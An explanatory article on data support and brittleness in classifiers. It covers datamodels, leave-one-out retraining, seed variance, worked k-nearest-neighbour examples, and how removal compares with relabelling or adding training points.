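# Brittleness and data support: the smallest set of training points whose removal flips a model's prediction

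## How a prediction depends on its training data

The data support of a prediction is, roughly, the smallest set of training points whose removal before training would make the resulting models get that prediction wrong. A prediction is brittle when its support is small relative to the training set, for instance a few dozen photographs out of fifty thousand. Brittleness matters to anyone who relies on a trained system, because every training set includes some points only because somebody happened to collect them, and a prediction that depends on a few such points could easily have been different. Statisticians have a closely related concern about published findings. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021) asked how much the conclusion of an economic study can change when the analyst drops less than 1% of the sample.

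### From dataset to margin

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. A learning algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, until it does well on a training set, a collection of inputs with their correct labels. Researchers then evaluate the classifier on test examples that were not used in training. Much of the work on data support uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

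In *MAGIC*, a paper on predicting the effects of data removal, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) divide machine learning into three steps: choosing the training data, running a learning algorithm on them, and evaluating the trained model. Together, these steps form a function that takes a dataset and returns a number. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) write this function as f(x; S), the outcome of training on the set S and then evaluating on the input x. The network design, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data are part of f and stay fixed, as does x, a single test example. Only S varies, and the question is how f(x; S) changes as training points are removed from S.

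For simple models, this function is easy to work with. Fitting a straight line by least squares has an exact formula, so the effect of deleting a point can be worked out with algebra. That effect can be drastic. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) reproduces a textbook case in which all the points lie along the line y = 2x except for one outlier at x = 5, y = 1.2. The least-squares line through all the points is nearly at right angles to the line through the other points alone, and it predicts every training value badly. Deep networks have no such formula, so finding the value of f for a new dataset requires training a network on it.

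The outcome has to be a number, and the obvious choice, 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, turns out to be too coarse. A classifier computes a raw score for every class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest. The margin uses these scores:

margin = (logit of the correct class) − (highest logit among the other classes)

Suppose a network classifying a photo of a cat gives "cat" a score of 6.1, "dog" 4.8 and every other class less, so its margin is 1.3. If training without some points lowers the margin to 0.2, the prediction is still "cat", but it is much closer to an error, which occurs when the margin falls below zero. Ilyas and colleagues chose the margin because it captures such changes, which a record of right and wrong answers would miss. They also wanted to fit a linear function to the outcomes by least squares, which works poorly when the outcome takes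 only two values.

### Taking points away

Data support concerns what a model would have predicted if a given set of training points had been absent from the start. The direct way to find out is the retraining check, which involves removing those points, rerunning the same learning algorithm from the beginning, and looking at the new margin. Deleting the files after training isn't enough, because the points have already affected the model's parameters.

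Retraining the model without the candidate points is slow, but it requires almost no assumptions. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that it works for any class of model, whereas the faster estimators rely on assumptions that often fail for deep networks, such as convexity (roughly, that the training loss has a single valley with one bottom). If rerunning the analysis without a set of points changes the result, the result is conclusively non-robust, even if the analyst found the set by a crude approximation or a lucky guess. Broderick and colleagues make this observation about statistical estimates.

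The simplest method, leave-one-out removal, retrains the model without one training point and compares its prediction with that of a model trained on all the data. It dates back at least to 1982, when the statisticians Cook and Weisberg described it for regression as case deletion diagnostics. Testing every point in a training set of n points requires training n + 1 models. Ilyas and colleagues could train a small CIFAR-10 network on half the images in 17 seconds on one high-end chip. At that rate, the 50,001 networks needed for CIFAR-10 would take about ten days to train, or perhaps twenty if training on nearly all the images takes twice as long. That is inconvenient but feasible for a small image classifier, and infeasible for a large language model.

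Sometimes a single training point strongly affects a single prediction. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for pairs of a training image and a test image in which including the training image made the model much more likely to classify the test image correctly. When the estimated increase exceeded 40 percentage points, the two images were almost always near duplicates or came from a set of photos taken together. More than 80% of the pairs fell below that level, and these were mostly very similar images from different sets.

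Near duplicates also show why leave-one-out results can be a poor guide to a data support, which is a group of points. Suppose a training set contains four almost identical pictures of the same unusual truck, and the test set contains a fifth. Removing any one of the four may barely change the margin, because three remain, but removing all four may reduce it sharply. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the joint effect of a group of related training points is often larger than the sum of their individual effects.

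Instead of retraining for every point or group of interest, researchers use an attribution method, which scores training points by their effect on a given model output. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual convention, in which the size of a score gives the strength of the effect and the sign shows whether the point reinforces the behaviour or works against it. Some methods train many models on different subsets of the data and infer each point's effect from the results. Others use gradients, which measure how each example would change the parameters, to estimate the effect of a removal from one or a few trained models. The estimate for one point is called its influence score. Scores from both kinds of method are predictions about what retraining would show, and retraining can prove them wrong.

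### The same data, different models

For neural networks, f(x; S) is a random variable, even for a fixed dataset S. Training starts from random parameter values and goes through the data in a random order, and image classifiers are usually also trained on randomly flipped or shifted copies of each picture. Two training runs on identical data therefore produce different networks.

Networks trained with different random seeds have nearly the same overall accuracy, which makes it easy to overlook how much their predictions can differ on individual examples. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. The average accuracy was 94.42%, but test image 776 was classified correctly in only 36.2% of the runs, and image 796 in 60.7%.

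Comparing just two trained networks can make a prediction seem to depend on a training point that has no effect on it. A network trained on the full data classifies image 796 correctly with probability 0.607. If one network is trained on the full data and another without an irrelevant point, the chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.607 × 0.393, or about 24%.

Jordan confirms that repeated training runs produce the same network when all the random seeds are fixed, but the result is sensitive to tiny changes. Jordan trained pairs of networks with identical seeds, multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 in one network of each pair. After long training, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test predictions, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch of data had a similar effect. Deleting a training point changes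 at least one batch, so a flip under fixed seeds may have very little to do with the content of the deleted image.

Ilyas and Engstrom make a good case for asking how a prediction depends on the training data when the random seed is fixed. Somebody investigating one deployed model wants to know about that model, not an average over other models that could have been trained on the same data. Ilyas and Engstrom call this single-model attribution. To make it tractable, they consider only training procedures that respond smoothly to small changes in the weight of each data point, which many standard procedures do not. Data support instead describes what a learning algorithm tends to produce from a dataset, so the relevant quantity is the margin averaged over many training runs.

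The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of training runs, so halving it takes four times as many models. The effect of one point among thousands is also usually tiny compared with the noise, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) warns that a stable estimate for a single removal may take an extremely large number of runs. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 runs to measure the individual effects of just 50 training sequences on GPT2-small, a tiny language model by current standards. For each of 50 seeds, the experiment trained one model on all 1,024 sequences and 50 more with one sequence missing from each. Within each seed, the runs shared their starting weights and data order, and the deleted sequence left its batch one short, so later batches stayed the same. This pairing removes some of the noise, but given Jordan's results,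 it probably doesn't remove all of it.

Pre-training a language model from scratch is noisy too. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation across runs of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. These figures are rough because each comes from five models. Still, varying either source of randomness alone seems to produce nearly as much variation as varying both, as Jordan found for fully trained image classifiers.

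Averaging a point's effect over training runs can also hide how much that effect varies. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, imagine two training points that both look harmful. Removing the first raises accuracy by 0.1% every time, while removing the second raises it by 1% in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing, so their average effects are equal. Someone who will retrain only once should remove the first point, while someone who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second. They propose measuring a point's influence by how easily a statistical test could tell models trained with it from models trained without it, given the ordinary variation between runs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, likewise treat each run as a draw from a distribution over models. In a toy regression, they found a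 point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more from run to run.

A prediction can also flip according to the average margin even though most of the individual models still get the example right. If removing some points leaves the margin at +1 in six runs out of ten and at −2 in the other four, the average is −0.2.

### Too many sets to try

Even with a reliable retraining check, searching exhaustively for the smallest set that flips a prediction quickly becomes impractical, because the number of possible sets grows so fast with their size. The search would check every single point, then every pair, then every triple, and stop at the first success. Broderick and colleagues give the example of dropping 4 points from a dataset of 400. There are about 1.05 billion ways to choose the 4 points, so at one second per analysis, trying them all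 would take more than 33 years.

Exhaustive search is far harder for image classifiers. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 contain about 1.25 billion pairs, so even at 17 seconds to train each network, testing every pair just once would take one chip more than 670 years. Removing a pair is also seldom enough to flip a prediction. Ilyas and colleagues found that for half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images makes the models wrong. The number of ways to choose 200 images from 50,000 has 565 digits, so adding more chips would not make it feasible to test them all.

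The same arithmetic makes other exact approaches impractical. The Shapley value, a scheme from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, could in principle measure each training point's contribution, but Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) note in *Bergson* that computing it exactly means training on every possible subset of the data. There are 2 to the power n subsets, which for 400 points is a 121-digit number. The methods in their software library avoid this by assuming that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of the effects of removing its members one by one. Under that assumption, which fails for the four trucks, a search only needs to score each point and sort the scores.

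The count also limits what retraining can establish. Suppose a search finds nine images, and retraining many times without them confirms that the prediction flips. The support then has at most nine members. Showing that it has exactly nine would require ruling out every smaller set, and there are about 10 to the power 33 sets of eight alone.

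## What data support is, and what it is not

Ilyas and colleagues define the data support of a test example x as the smallest subset R of the training set S such that classifiers trained on the rest of S misclassify x on average. They add in a footnote that an example counts as misclassified when its expected margin is below zero. In symbols:

SUPPORT(x) = the smallest R ⊂ S such that E[f(x; S∖R)] < 0

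Here S∖R is the training set without the points in R, f is the trained model's margin on x, and E is the average over training runs.

"Smallest" means having the fewest points, which is a stronger condition than being impossible to shrink. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, call a set minimal if no part of it would suffice, and minimum if no set with fewer members would. They apply the distinction to the features of an input, such as the pixels of an image, but it also matters for training points. Suppose a margin of 3 is the sum of contributions from four training points: 4, 2, 2 and −5. Removing the first point brings the margin to −1, so the support size is 1. Removing both points that contribute 2 also brings it to −1, and putting either back makes the margin positive again. That pair is therefore minimal, but it has twice as many points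 as the smallest set. A search that removes a large set and then puts points back for as long as the prediction stays flipped may stop at a set like this.

A support is defined by changing only the training set, so it depends on the training procedure as well as the test example. A different network trained on the same photographs may have a larger support for the same test image, or one made up of different photographs.

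Because the definition averages margins over runs, it can count x as misclassified even when most runs get it right, as in the earlier case of six runs at +1 and four at −2. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and keep zero as a natural threshold. Another of their experiments suggests that the average and the majority of runs usually agree. They trained 200 networks on the same random subset of CIFAR-10 and tested, for each test image, whether its 200 margins could have come from a normal distribution. The p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they would be if the margins were normally distributed. A normal distribution is symmetric, so its average is below zero exactly when more than half of the runs fail. But the subset was random, and the margins might be distributed differently when the training set lacks the images most useful for one prediction.

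The margin also requires a known correct label, so data support is undefined for an unlabelled input. An example that the models already get wrong has a support of size zero, because the condition is met without removing any training points.

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, use a definition without these limits. They look for the smallest set of training points whose removal would have changed the predicted label, whether or not that label was right. They study two-class text classifiers based on a form of logistic regression that has a single best solution for each training set, so they don't need to average over runs. Apart from the averaging, the two definitions agree on correct predictions, but they differ on mistakes. One classifier labelled a favourable film review negative, although the reviewer wrote that the film "manages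 to transcend" its plot. Removing one negative training review, which also contained the words "sex" and "drugs", would have reversed the prediction. In another case, a classifier did not give an A to a student's essay about a brave cyclist, although the human graders had. Removing one training essay, about the mood of a memoir, would have changed the prediction to an A.

Under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, both of these texts have a support size of zero. That answer would be useless to Yang, Jain and Wallace, who want to help people contest automated decisions. The student, for example, could argue that an essay about a memoir has no bearing on one about a cyclist. Ilyas and colleagues instead want to know how robust a correct prediction is to the removal of training data.

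The terms can also be confusing, because a smaller support means a more brittle prediction. *TRAK* (2023), a paper on a faster attribution method, describes the sets that such searches find as lower bounds on brittleness, so they are upper bounds on support size.

### A vote among five neighbours

We can work out the support by hand for one simple classifier, k-nearest neighbours, which stores the training points and gives a new input the majority label of the k stored points closest to it. With two classes and an odd k, the vote cannot tie. The procedure is deterministic, and the correct class's lead in the vote can serve as the margin.

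Let k be 5, let the correct class of x be A, and let the nine training points closest to x, from nearest to farthest, have the labels

A A A B A B B A B

The first five points vote 4 to 1 for A. When one of them is removed from the training set, the sixth point takes its place, and so on.

| Points removed | Labels of the five nearest | Vote, A to B |
|---|---|---|
| none | A A A B A | 4 to 1 |
| 1st | A A B A B | 3 to 2 |
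| 1st and 2nd | A B A B B | 2 to 3 |

The support size is 2, because removing two points flips the prediction and removing one never does. Removing any one of the four A's among the first five leaves a vote of 3 to 2, removing the B leaves 4 to 1, and removing a more distant point doesn't change the vote.

A general bound gives the same lower limit without checking cases. According to *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2020), a prediction cannot change as long as the number of altered training points is at most

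⌈(s_a − s_b + t)/2⌉ − 1

where s_a and s_b are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, t is 1 or 0 depending on which of them a tie would favour, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 4 votes to 1, this comes to 1 for either value of t.

Class A wins as long as the third-nearest A is closer to x than the third-nearest B. Here the third-nearest B is the seventh-nearest point overall, and four A's are closer. Flipping the prediction means removing all but two of those four, so the support size is exactly 4 − 2 = 2.

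The vote alone does not determine the support size. Suppose the order were A A A B A A A B B. The five nearest points are the same as before and again vote 4 to 1, but the third B is now in ninth place, with six A's closer than it, so the support size is 4. The k nearest points determine the label, but how easily it would flip also depends on points farther away. Barceló and colleagues describe a common view that nearest-neighbour classifiers are self-explanatory because anyone can look up the k training points that determined a label. Those points alone are not enough to work out the support size.

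More distant points can also matter indirectly. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) distinguishes direct influence, where a tampered training point changes which neighbours vote, from indirect influence, where the tampered point is not among the neighbours. For instance, if an analyst picks k by testing which value works best on the training data, every training point can affect that choice. The worked example avoids this by fixing k at 5.

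Removing extra points can also undo a flip. After the 1st and 2nd points are removed, B wins 3 to 2. If the nearest B is also removed, the 8th point, an A, moves into the top five, and A wins 3 to 2 again. So removing a large set may fail to flip a prediction even when removing a smaller set within it would flip it.

### More than one smallest set

Removing any two of the four A's among the first five points (the 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 5th) flips the prediction, so the pair in the table is one of six sets of size 2. Each of the four points is in only three of these pairs, and some pairs, such as {1st, 2nd} and {3rd, 5th}, have no point in common.

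The support size is thus a single number, but many sets may qualify as "the" data support. Ilyas and colleagues chose the word "support" because it refers to training images whose presence is necessary for a correct classification. In the example, if all the other points stay, at least one of the 1st and 2nd points must stay too, though neither is necessary by itself. The same is true of the 3rd and 5th.

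Yang, Jain and Wallace list this non-uniqueness among the limitations of their method because it complicates challenges to a model's predictions. A student might discredit one set of training essays, while the school points to a different set whose removal would also have changed the grade. They add that when training is random, which points are in the set may depend on the seed. Averaging the margin over many runs removes that dependence in principle, but the number of runs is limited, so chance may still decide which set a search reports when removing either of two sets reduces the margin by nearly the same amount.

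### Fixing the size instead of the outcome

Statisticians often look for a most influential set, the set of a fixed size k whose removal changes a chosen quantity the most. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, define the influence of a set R as φ(β̂) − φ(β̂₋R), where β̂ is a regression estimate, β̂₋R is the estimate after dropping R, and φ is a quantity computed from the estimate, such as a treatment effect or a predicted value. A most influential set of size k is any set of k points that maximizes this difference. Using φ searches for the largest decrease in the quantity, and using −φ searches for the largest increase.

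Data support fixes the effect of removal, a margin below zero, and minimises the number of points removed. The most influential set of size k is instead the set of k points whose removal lowers the margin most. It exists for every k below the number of data points, whether or not removing it changes any conclusion. In the first nearest-neighbour example, A starts with a lead of 3 votes. The best removal of one point cuts the lead to 1, of two points to −1, of three points also to −1, and of four points to −3. The support size is the smallest k at which the largest possible drop exceeds the original margin, which here is 2. Finding the most influential set for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on would therefore also find the support.

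Finding the most influential set of training points is hard because the best set of three need not contain the best single point, as Konrad and Kuschnig show with an example of five data points. Scoring points one at a time and taking the highest scorers can therefore miss the most influential set. This shortcut takes little computation, though, because the same scores can be used for sets of every size, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out.

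### Changing labels

A person with access to the training data could change the labels of some points instead of removing them. Researchers who study sabotage call this a label-flipping attack. Relabelling usually takes fewer points than removal. In the vote among neighbours, changing an A to a B takes a vote from A and gives it to B. Removing the A also takes a vote from A, but the next point in line replaces it, and that point may be another A. With the order A A A B A A A B B, flipping the prediction takes four removals but only two relabellings. With the original order, both methods take two because the next points in line are B's.

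Ilyas and colleagues compared relabelling training images with removing them, using the same 300 CIFAR-10 test images for both. For each test image, they found the wrong class with the highest average score across about 10,000 networks trained on the full data. They then gave that label to the training images that their attribution method ranked as most helpful to the correct prediction, changing from 2 to 256 labels. After training 20 networks on each altered dataset, they estimated how many changed labels would bring the average margin to zero. For half of the test images, 35 were enough, whereas removal took up to about 200. The true number for relabelling may be lower, since they chose the training images for their estimated effect when removed.

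A prediction can therefore be easy to flip by relabelling even when its data support is large. Giving 35 images the same wrong label trains the network to associate them with that class, whereas if the images are removed, the network can still learn the correct class from those that remain.

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, searched directly for the smallest set of training points to relabel, using logistic regression on loan records and several text datasets. They compared the average size of these sets with that of the sets selected by Yang, Jain and Wallace's removal method.

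| Dataset | Training points | Average removed | Average relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 21,120 | 440.4 | 67.0 |
| Movie reviews | 6,920 | 636.8 | 138.5 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 411.6 | 49.3 |

Relabelling takes fewer points than removal on all three datasets, but the exact ratios are uncertain. Yang, Jain and Wallace had themselves reported average removals of only 151 and 303 points for the movie reviews, depending on how they represented the text, and relabelling has almost no advantage over the lower figure. The relabelling sets are also predictions from influence scores, and many failed when the model was retrained. When Yang, Xu and Yu relabelled the chosen points and retrained, between 39% and 87% of test predictions flipped, depending on the dataset and the text representation, although their abstract says that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points "can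 always flip a prediction". On the essays, the search found a set for about three quarters of the test points, and only about half of those sets flipped the prediction.

Their experiments with deliberately corrupted data show a more convincing use for relabelling. As they raised the share of wrong labels from zero to a half, the average number of relabellings needed to flip a prediction fell. Accuracy hardly changed until the share passed 30%, so below that level the number of relabellings was a better sign of the damage. The number rose again as the share went from a half to 90%, which makes sense because, with two classes, a dataset with nearly every label wrong is almost a clean dataset with the class names swapped.

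In another experiment, they gave each loan applicant a meaningless tag, X or Y, and relabelled 90% of the creditworthy applicants with tag X as defaulters. For misclassified test applicants with tag X, an average of 60% of the points the search selected for relabelling came from the corrupted group, compared with 23% for those with tag Y. The search did help to locate the cause of the errors, even though it used no information about which labels were false.

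### Adding points

A prediction that survives the removal of many training points can still be easy to flip by adding a few, because removal is limited to existing data, while someone adding points can choose their content. In a vote among five neighbours, three new B's placed closer to x than any existing point always win, even if thousands of A's surround x and the support size is in the thousands. In the original example, flipping the prediction takes three added points or two removed points, so neither number is a guide to the other.

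*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) treats replacing, adding and removing training points as three separate attacks. Its experiments applied all three to nearest-neighbour classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. Robustness rose with k, the number of neighbours that vote, while accuracy on untampered data fell slightly. For additions, robustness rose because, as in the example, an attacker needs a majority of the voters, and a larger k means a larger majority.

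Support size measures how much a prediction depends on the existing training data, and it is informative even when nobody intends any harm. The number of added points needed to flip the prediction instead measures exposure to an attacker, or to bad data that may arrive later.

### Necessary and sufficient sets

A person who asks which training points are behind a prediction may want to know which points would have been enough to produce it. In the original vote among neighbours, any three of the four A's in the first five places form such a sufficient set, because they guarantee the label A no matter how many other points are removed. To flip the prediction, a removal must include at least one point from every sufficient set, and the smallest removal that does this is two of the four A's.

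Adding more A's close to x raises the support size but doesn't change the size of the smallest sufficient set. With the order A A A B A A A B B, any three of the six A's ahead of the third B are sufficient, so the smallest sufficient set still has three members, while the support size has risen from 2 to 4.

*Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) studies a stricter kind of sufficiency that does not depend on the learning algorithm. It assumes that the true classification rule belongs to a fixed class. A subset of the training data then proves that x has label y if every rule in the class that fits the subset gives x the label y. The paper calls such a subset a certificate. Other researchers use that word for a proof that no small removal of training data can change a prediction.

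Straight-line classifiers in the plane are a simple example. If x lies inside a triangle of three positive training points, every line that puts all three on its positive side also puts x there, so these three points are enough to prove that x is positive. In d dimensions, d + 1 points are enough, by a theorem of Carathéodory, even if x has a thousand positive points around it. But x could be negative only if every positive point on one side of some line through x were removed. That could mean removing hundreds of points, so the support can be much larger than the proof.

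The opposite can also happen. Suppose exactly one of n items is positive, and the training set consists of n − 1 items labeled negative. The remaining item, which is the test item, must be positive, but proving it requires all n − 1 training points, because any item with an unknown label could be the positive one. Suppose also that the learning algorithm picks at random among the rules that fit its data, and that the margin is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If one training point is removed, two rules fit, and the average margin on the test item is 0. If two are removed, three rules fit and only one is right, so the average margin is −1/3 and the support size is 2, however large n is.

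Blum and colleagues show that the hollow star number determines how long these proofs can get. This number is the size of the largest set of labelled points that no rule in the class fits completely, but where some rule fits the rest if any single point is dropped. If the number is s, every label provable from the training data has a proof of at most s − 1 points, and for some training sets no shorter proof exists.

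The upper limit holds because a smallest proof, with k points, forms a hollow star when combined with the test point under the wrong label. No rule fits all k + 1 points, because the proof forces the right label. Without the test point, the true rule fits the rest. Without any one of the other points, the remaining proof points no longer force the label, so some rule fits them and the wrongly labeled test point. The hollow star has k + 1 points, so k + 1 is at most s. For n items of which exactly one is positive, s is n. For straight-line classifiers through the origin in d dimensions, s is d + 1.

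Proofs that must hold despite errors in the data need more points. If up to b labels may be wrong and the training sample is large enough, Blum and colleagues combine b + 1 separate proofs into one with at most (b + 1)(s − 1) points. The b errors can affect at most b of these proofs, so at least one stays intact.

This kind of proof requires a class of rules narrow enough for the data to exclude some labels. Modern image classifiers can usually fit almost any assignment of labels to their training images. For a new photograph, some setting of the network's parameters will therefore fit all the training data and still give the wrong label, so no set of training images proves the right one. The photograph can still have a data support, because the support depends on which classifier the learning algorithm tends to produce among those that fit the data.

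## Estimating data support in image classifiers

A neural network's training set has far too many subsets to find a data support by brute force. For each test image, Ilyas and colleagues instead fit a datamodel, a simple function that predicts the margin from which training images were present. They use the datamodel to choose which images to remove, then retrain without them to check whether the prediction flips. Their main experiments, from 2022, use a ResNet-9, a small image classifier that gets 93% of the CIFAR-10 test images right when trained on the full training set.

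### Fitting a datamodel

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 of these networks, each on a different random half of the 50,000 training images. For each network, they recorded its training images and its margin on each test image. The same networks can be reused for every test image, so each additional datamodel requires another regression but no more training. For more than 30% of the test images, the networks were either all correct or all wrong, so recording correctness instead of margins would have left the regression no variation to fit.

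The datamodel is linear. Let s₁ be 1 if the first training image is in the subset S′ and 0 if it is not, let s₂ do the same for the second, and so on up to the number of training images, d. The predicted margin is then

g(S′) = θ₀ + θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + … + θ_d s_d

The weight θᵢ is the predicted gain in margin from including image i in the training set. The training images with the largest positive weights tend to look like the test image and share its class, while those with the most negative weights tend to look like it but belong to other classes.

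To find the weights, Ilyas and colleagues choose the vector w that minimises

(1/m) Σⱼ (w·1_{Sⱼ} − f(x; Sⱼ))² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

Here m is the number of networks, Sⱼ is the j-th random half, 1_{Sⱼ} is its list of zeros and ones, and f(x; Sⱼ) is the margin of the network trained on it. (The formula omits the constant θ₀ for brevity.) The first term is the average squared error of the predictions. The second is an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of every weight and so sets a weight to exactly zero unless the image improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. This kind of regression, called the lasso, suits the problem because most of the 50,000 training images probably have little to do with any one test image.

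λ controls the strength of the penalty. For each test image, Ilyas and colleagues tried 100 values and kept the one whose datamodel best predicted the margins of 50,000 held-out networks. With λ at zero, datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks made worse predictions on new subsets than penalised ones fitted to 10,000.

Feldman and Zhang's scores, which compare accuracy on a test image with and without a given training image, are a close relative. With random halves and enough networks, as Ilyas and colleagues prove, these scores are proportional to the weights from an unpenalised regression on right and wrong answers. They then changed one ingredient at a time and measured how well each version ranked the outcomes of different training subsets:

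| Estimator | Networks | Outcome recorded | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 25,000 | right or wrong | 0.028 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | right or wrong | 0.053 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | margin | 0.213 |
| L1-penalised regression | 100,000 | margin | 0.320 |

Switching to margins produced the largest single gain. A correlation of 0.32 is still far below the paper's headline result, a correlation above 0.99 between predicted and actual margins on random halves not used to fit the regression. The headline result benefits from averaging each actual margin over 100 networks trained on the same half, which removes most of the run-to-run noise. It also benefits from pooling all the test images. Some images have much higher margins than others on any half of the data, which would produce a strong correlation even if the datamodels captured nothing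 about individual training images. Plots for three randomly chosen test images also show the linear relationship within each image, so the result isn't only an effect of pooling.

### From weights to a set of images

Once the weights are known, finding the best set of a given size is easy. Under a linear datamodel, removing a set G from the full training set S subtracts the weights of its members:

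g(S∖G) = g(S) − (sum of θᵢ over the images i in G)

Removing the k images with the largest weights therefore lowers the predicted margin more than removing any other k images. If the weights are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3, the best pair to remove is the first two, for a predicted drop of 1.6, and the best three are that pair plus the third image. Each larger set only adds the next image in order, so sorting the 50,000 weights once is enough for every k.

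This set is the best according to the datamodel, which learned from random training sets of 25,000 images. A search for a small support involves training sets of 49,000 or more, with the missing images chosen for their effect. The linear formula may not hold for those sets, so Ilyas and colleagues retrained models to check.

### The guided search

They ran the search for 300 test images, 30 from each class. For each test image, they removed the k training images with the largest weights, for k = 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 640 and 1,280. For each k, they trained 20 networks from scratch on the remaining images and averaged the networks' margins on the test image.

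The goal is to find the number of removed images, k, at which the average margin reaches zero. This number usually falls between two of the tested sizes, so it is estimated with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that may fall or stay level as k grows but never rise. If noise makes the average margin at k = 20 slightly higher than at k = 10, the method replaces both with a common value. It then draws straight lines between the fitted values. Suppose the average margin is 1.0 after removing 80 images and −1.0 after removing 160. The line between them crosses zero at 120, which becomes the raw estimate.

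The method assumes that removing more of the top-weighted images never raises the margin. This isn't true of every classifier. In the vote among five neighbours, a third removal undid the flip. But the assumption follows from the linear datamodel as long as the removed images have positive weights, and the margins of five test images that Ilyas and colleagues plotted fell steadily as k grew. The grid stops at 1,280 images, 2.6% of the training set, so the search cannot find a crossing beyond that.

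To check the estimates, Ilyas and colleagues removed exactly the estimated number of images and retrained. Only 67% of the test images then had an average margin below zero. Many failures are to be expected, because the search targets a margin of exactly zero and a little noise can push the new average to either side. They then removed 20% more images from the top of each list, which would raise the example above from 120 to 144. This time 92% of the test images flipped, and they used the larger number as their final estimate.

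When the check succeeds, the estimate is an upper bound on support size. The true support could be far smaller, because the search tries only one set of each size. Ilyas and colleagues describe the checked estimates as strictly larger than the true support, but retraining shows only that they are at least as large. For the 8% of test images that failed the check (about 24 of the 300), the estimate could be too low.

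### Support sizes on CIFAR-10

About half of the 300 test images had an estimated support of 250 training images or fewer. More than a quarter had estimates below 100, and a fifth had estimates below 40, which is less than 0.08% of the training set. In a conference talk, Ilyas and colleagues showed a photograph that the model labelled "boat" with 71% confidence. Removing nine of the training images changed the label to "airplane".

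Ilyas and colleagues report different figures for the typical image in the same experiment. In the introduction to their paper, they write that half of the test images need fewer than 200 removals, but in the results section they give 250 or fewer. They describe both numbers as 0.4% of the training set of 50,000, which is correct for 200, but 250 is 0.5%. The safety margin might explain the difference, since 200 plus 20% is 240, but they don't say which numbers include it. The version in conference proceedings gives 200 images as 4% of the training set, which is ten times too high and presumably a misprint. The figure of 250 is safer to quote because it accompanies the description of the final estimates.

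To see how much the datamodels contributed, Ilyas and colleagues ran the same search with other ways of ranking the training images. One ranked them by how close their internal representations in the network were to the test image's. Two used gradients to estimate each image's influence, and another removed random images of the same class. The best of these baselines needed more than 600 removals per test image to flip a fifth of the test set, compared with fewer than 40 for the datamodels. Retraining confirmed only 60% of the baseline estimates.

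The datamodels used 300,000 networks, so part of their advantage might have come from averaging away noise. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues combined the rankings based on internal representations from up to 1,000 networks. This did not noticeably change the size of the effects.

The gap between 40 and 600 also shows that these estimates depend on the ranking of training points as well as on the test image. A worse ranking makes the same predictions look much less brittle. A better ranking than the datamodels' could lower the estimates again, so the true supports may be smaller than the 2022 figures.

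### How well predicted removals match real ones

The search depends on datamodels accurately predicting the effects of removals that are very different from random halves of the training set. Ilyas and colleagues tested this more broadly by removing 30 different sets of training images for each test image, using five selection rules at each of six sizes from 10 to 1,280 images. Two rules chose the images with the largest or the most negative datamodel weights, and the other three used the top choices of three baselines. For each set, they compared the datamodel's predicted change in margin with the change after retraining. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10.

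They repeated the experiment on Functional Map of the World, which contains satellite photographs sorted into 62 kinds of land use. The correlation was 0.90 with 21,404 training images and a larger network, a ResNet-18. This task is much harder, and the network classified only 34% of the test images correctly, so the agreement does not depend on the model being accurate.

Both figures pool removals of very different sizes. Taking out 1,280 helpful images obviously does more than taking out 10, and a method that knew little else would still get a respectable correlation. Several further tests are harder to explain away:

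- Ilyas and colleagues removed up to 2,560 images that the datamodel had given a weight of exactly zero. The margin hardly moved, even though half as many top-weighted images are more than enough to flip most predictions.
- They removed up to 10,240 top-weighted images, a fifth of the dataset. The predictions became noisier but still tracked the results.
- They retrained with a ResNet-18 in place of the ResNet-9 on which they had fitted the CIFAR-10 datamodels. Accuracy dropped somewhat, but the predictions remained useful.

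The last result suggests that different networks rely on many of the same training images. Their supports may differ in size, though, because a network that starts with a larger margin can lose the same amount of margin and still classify the test image correctly.

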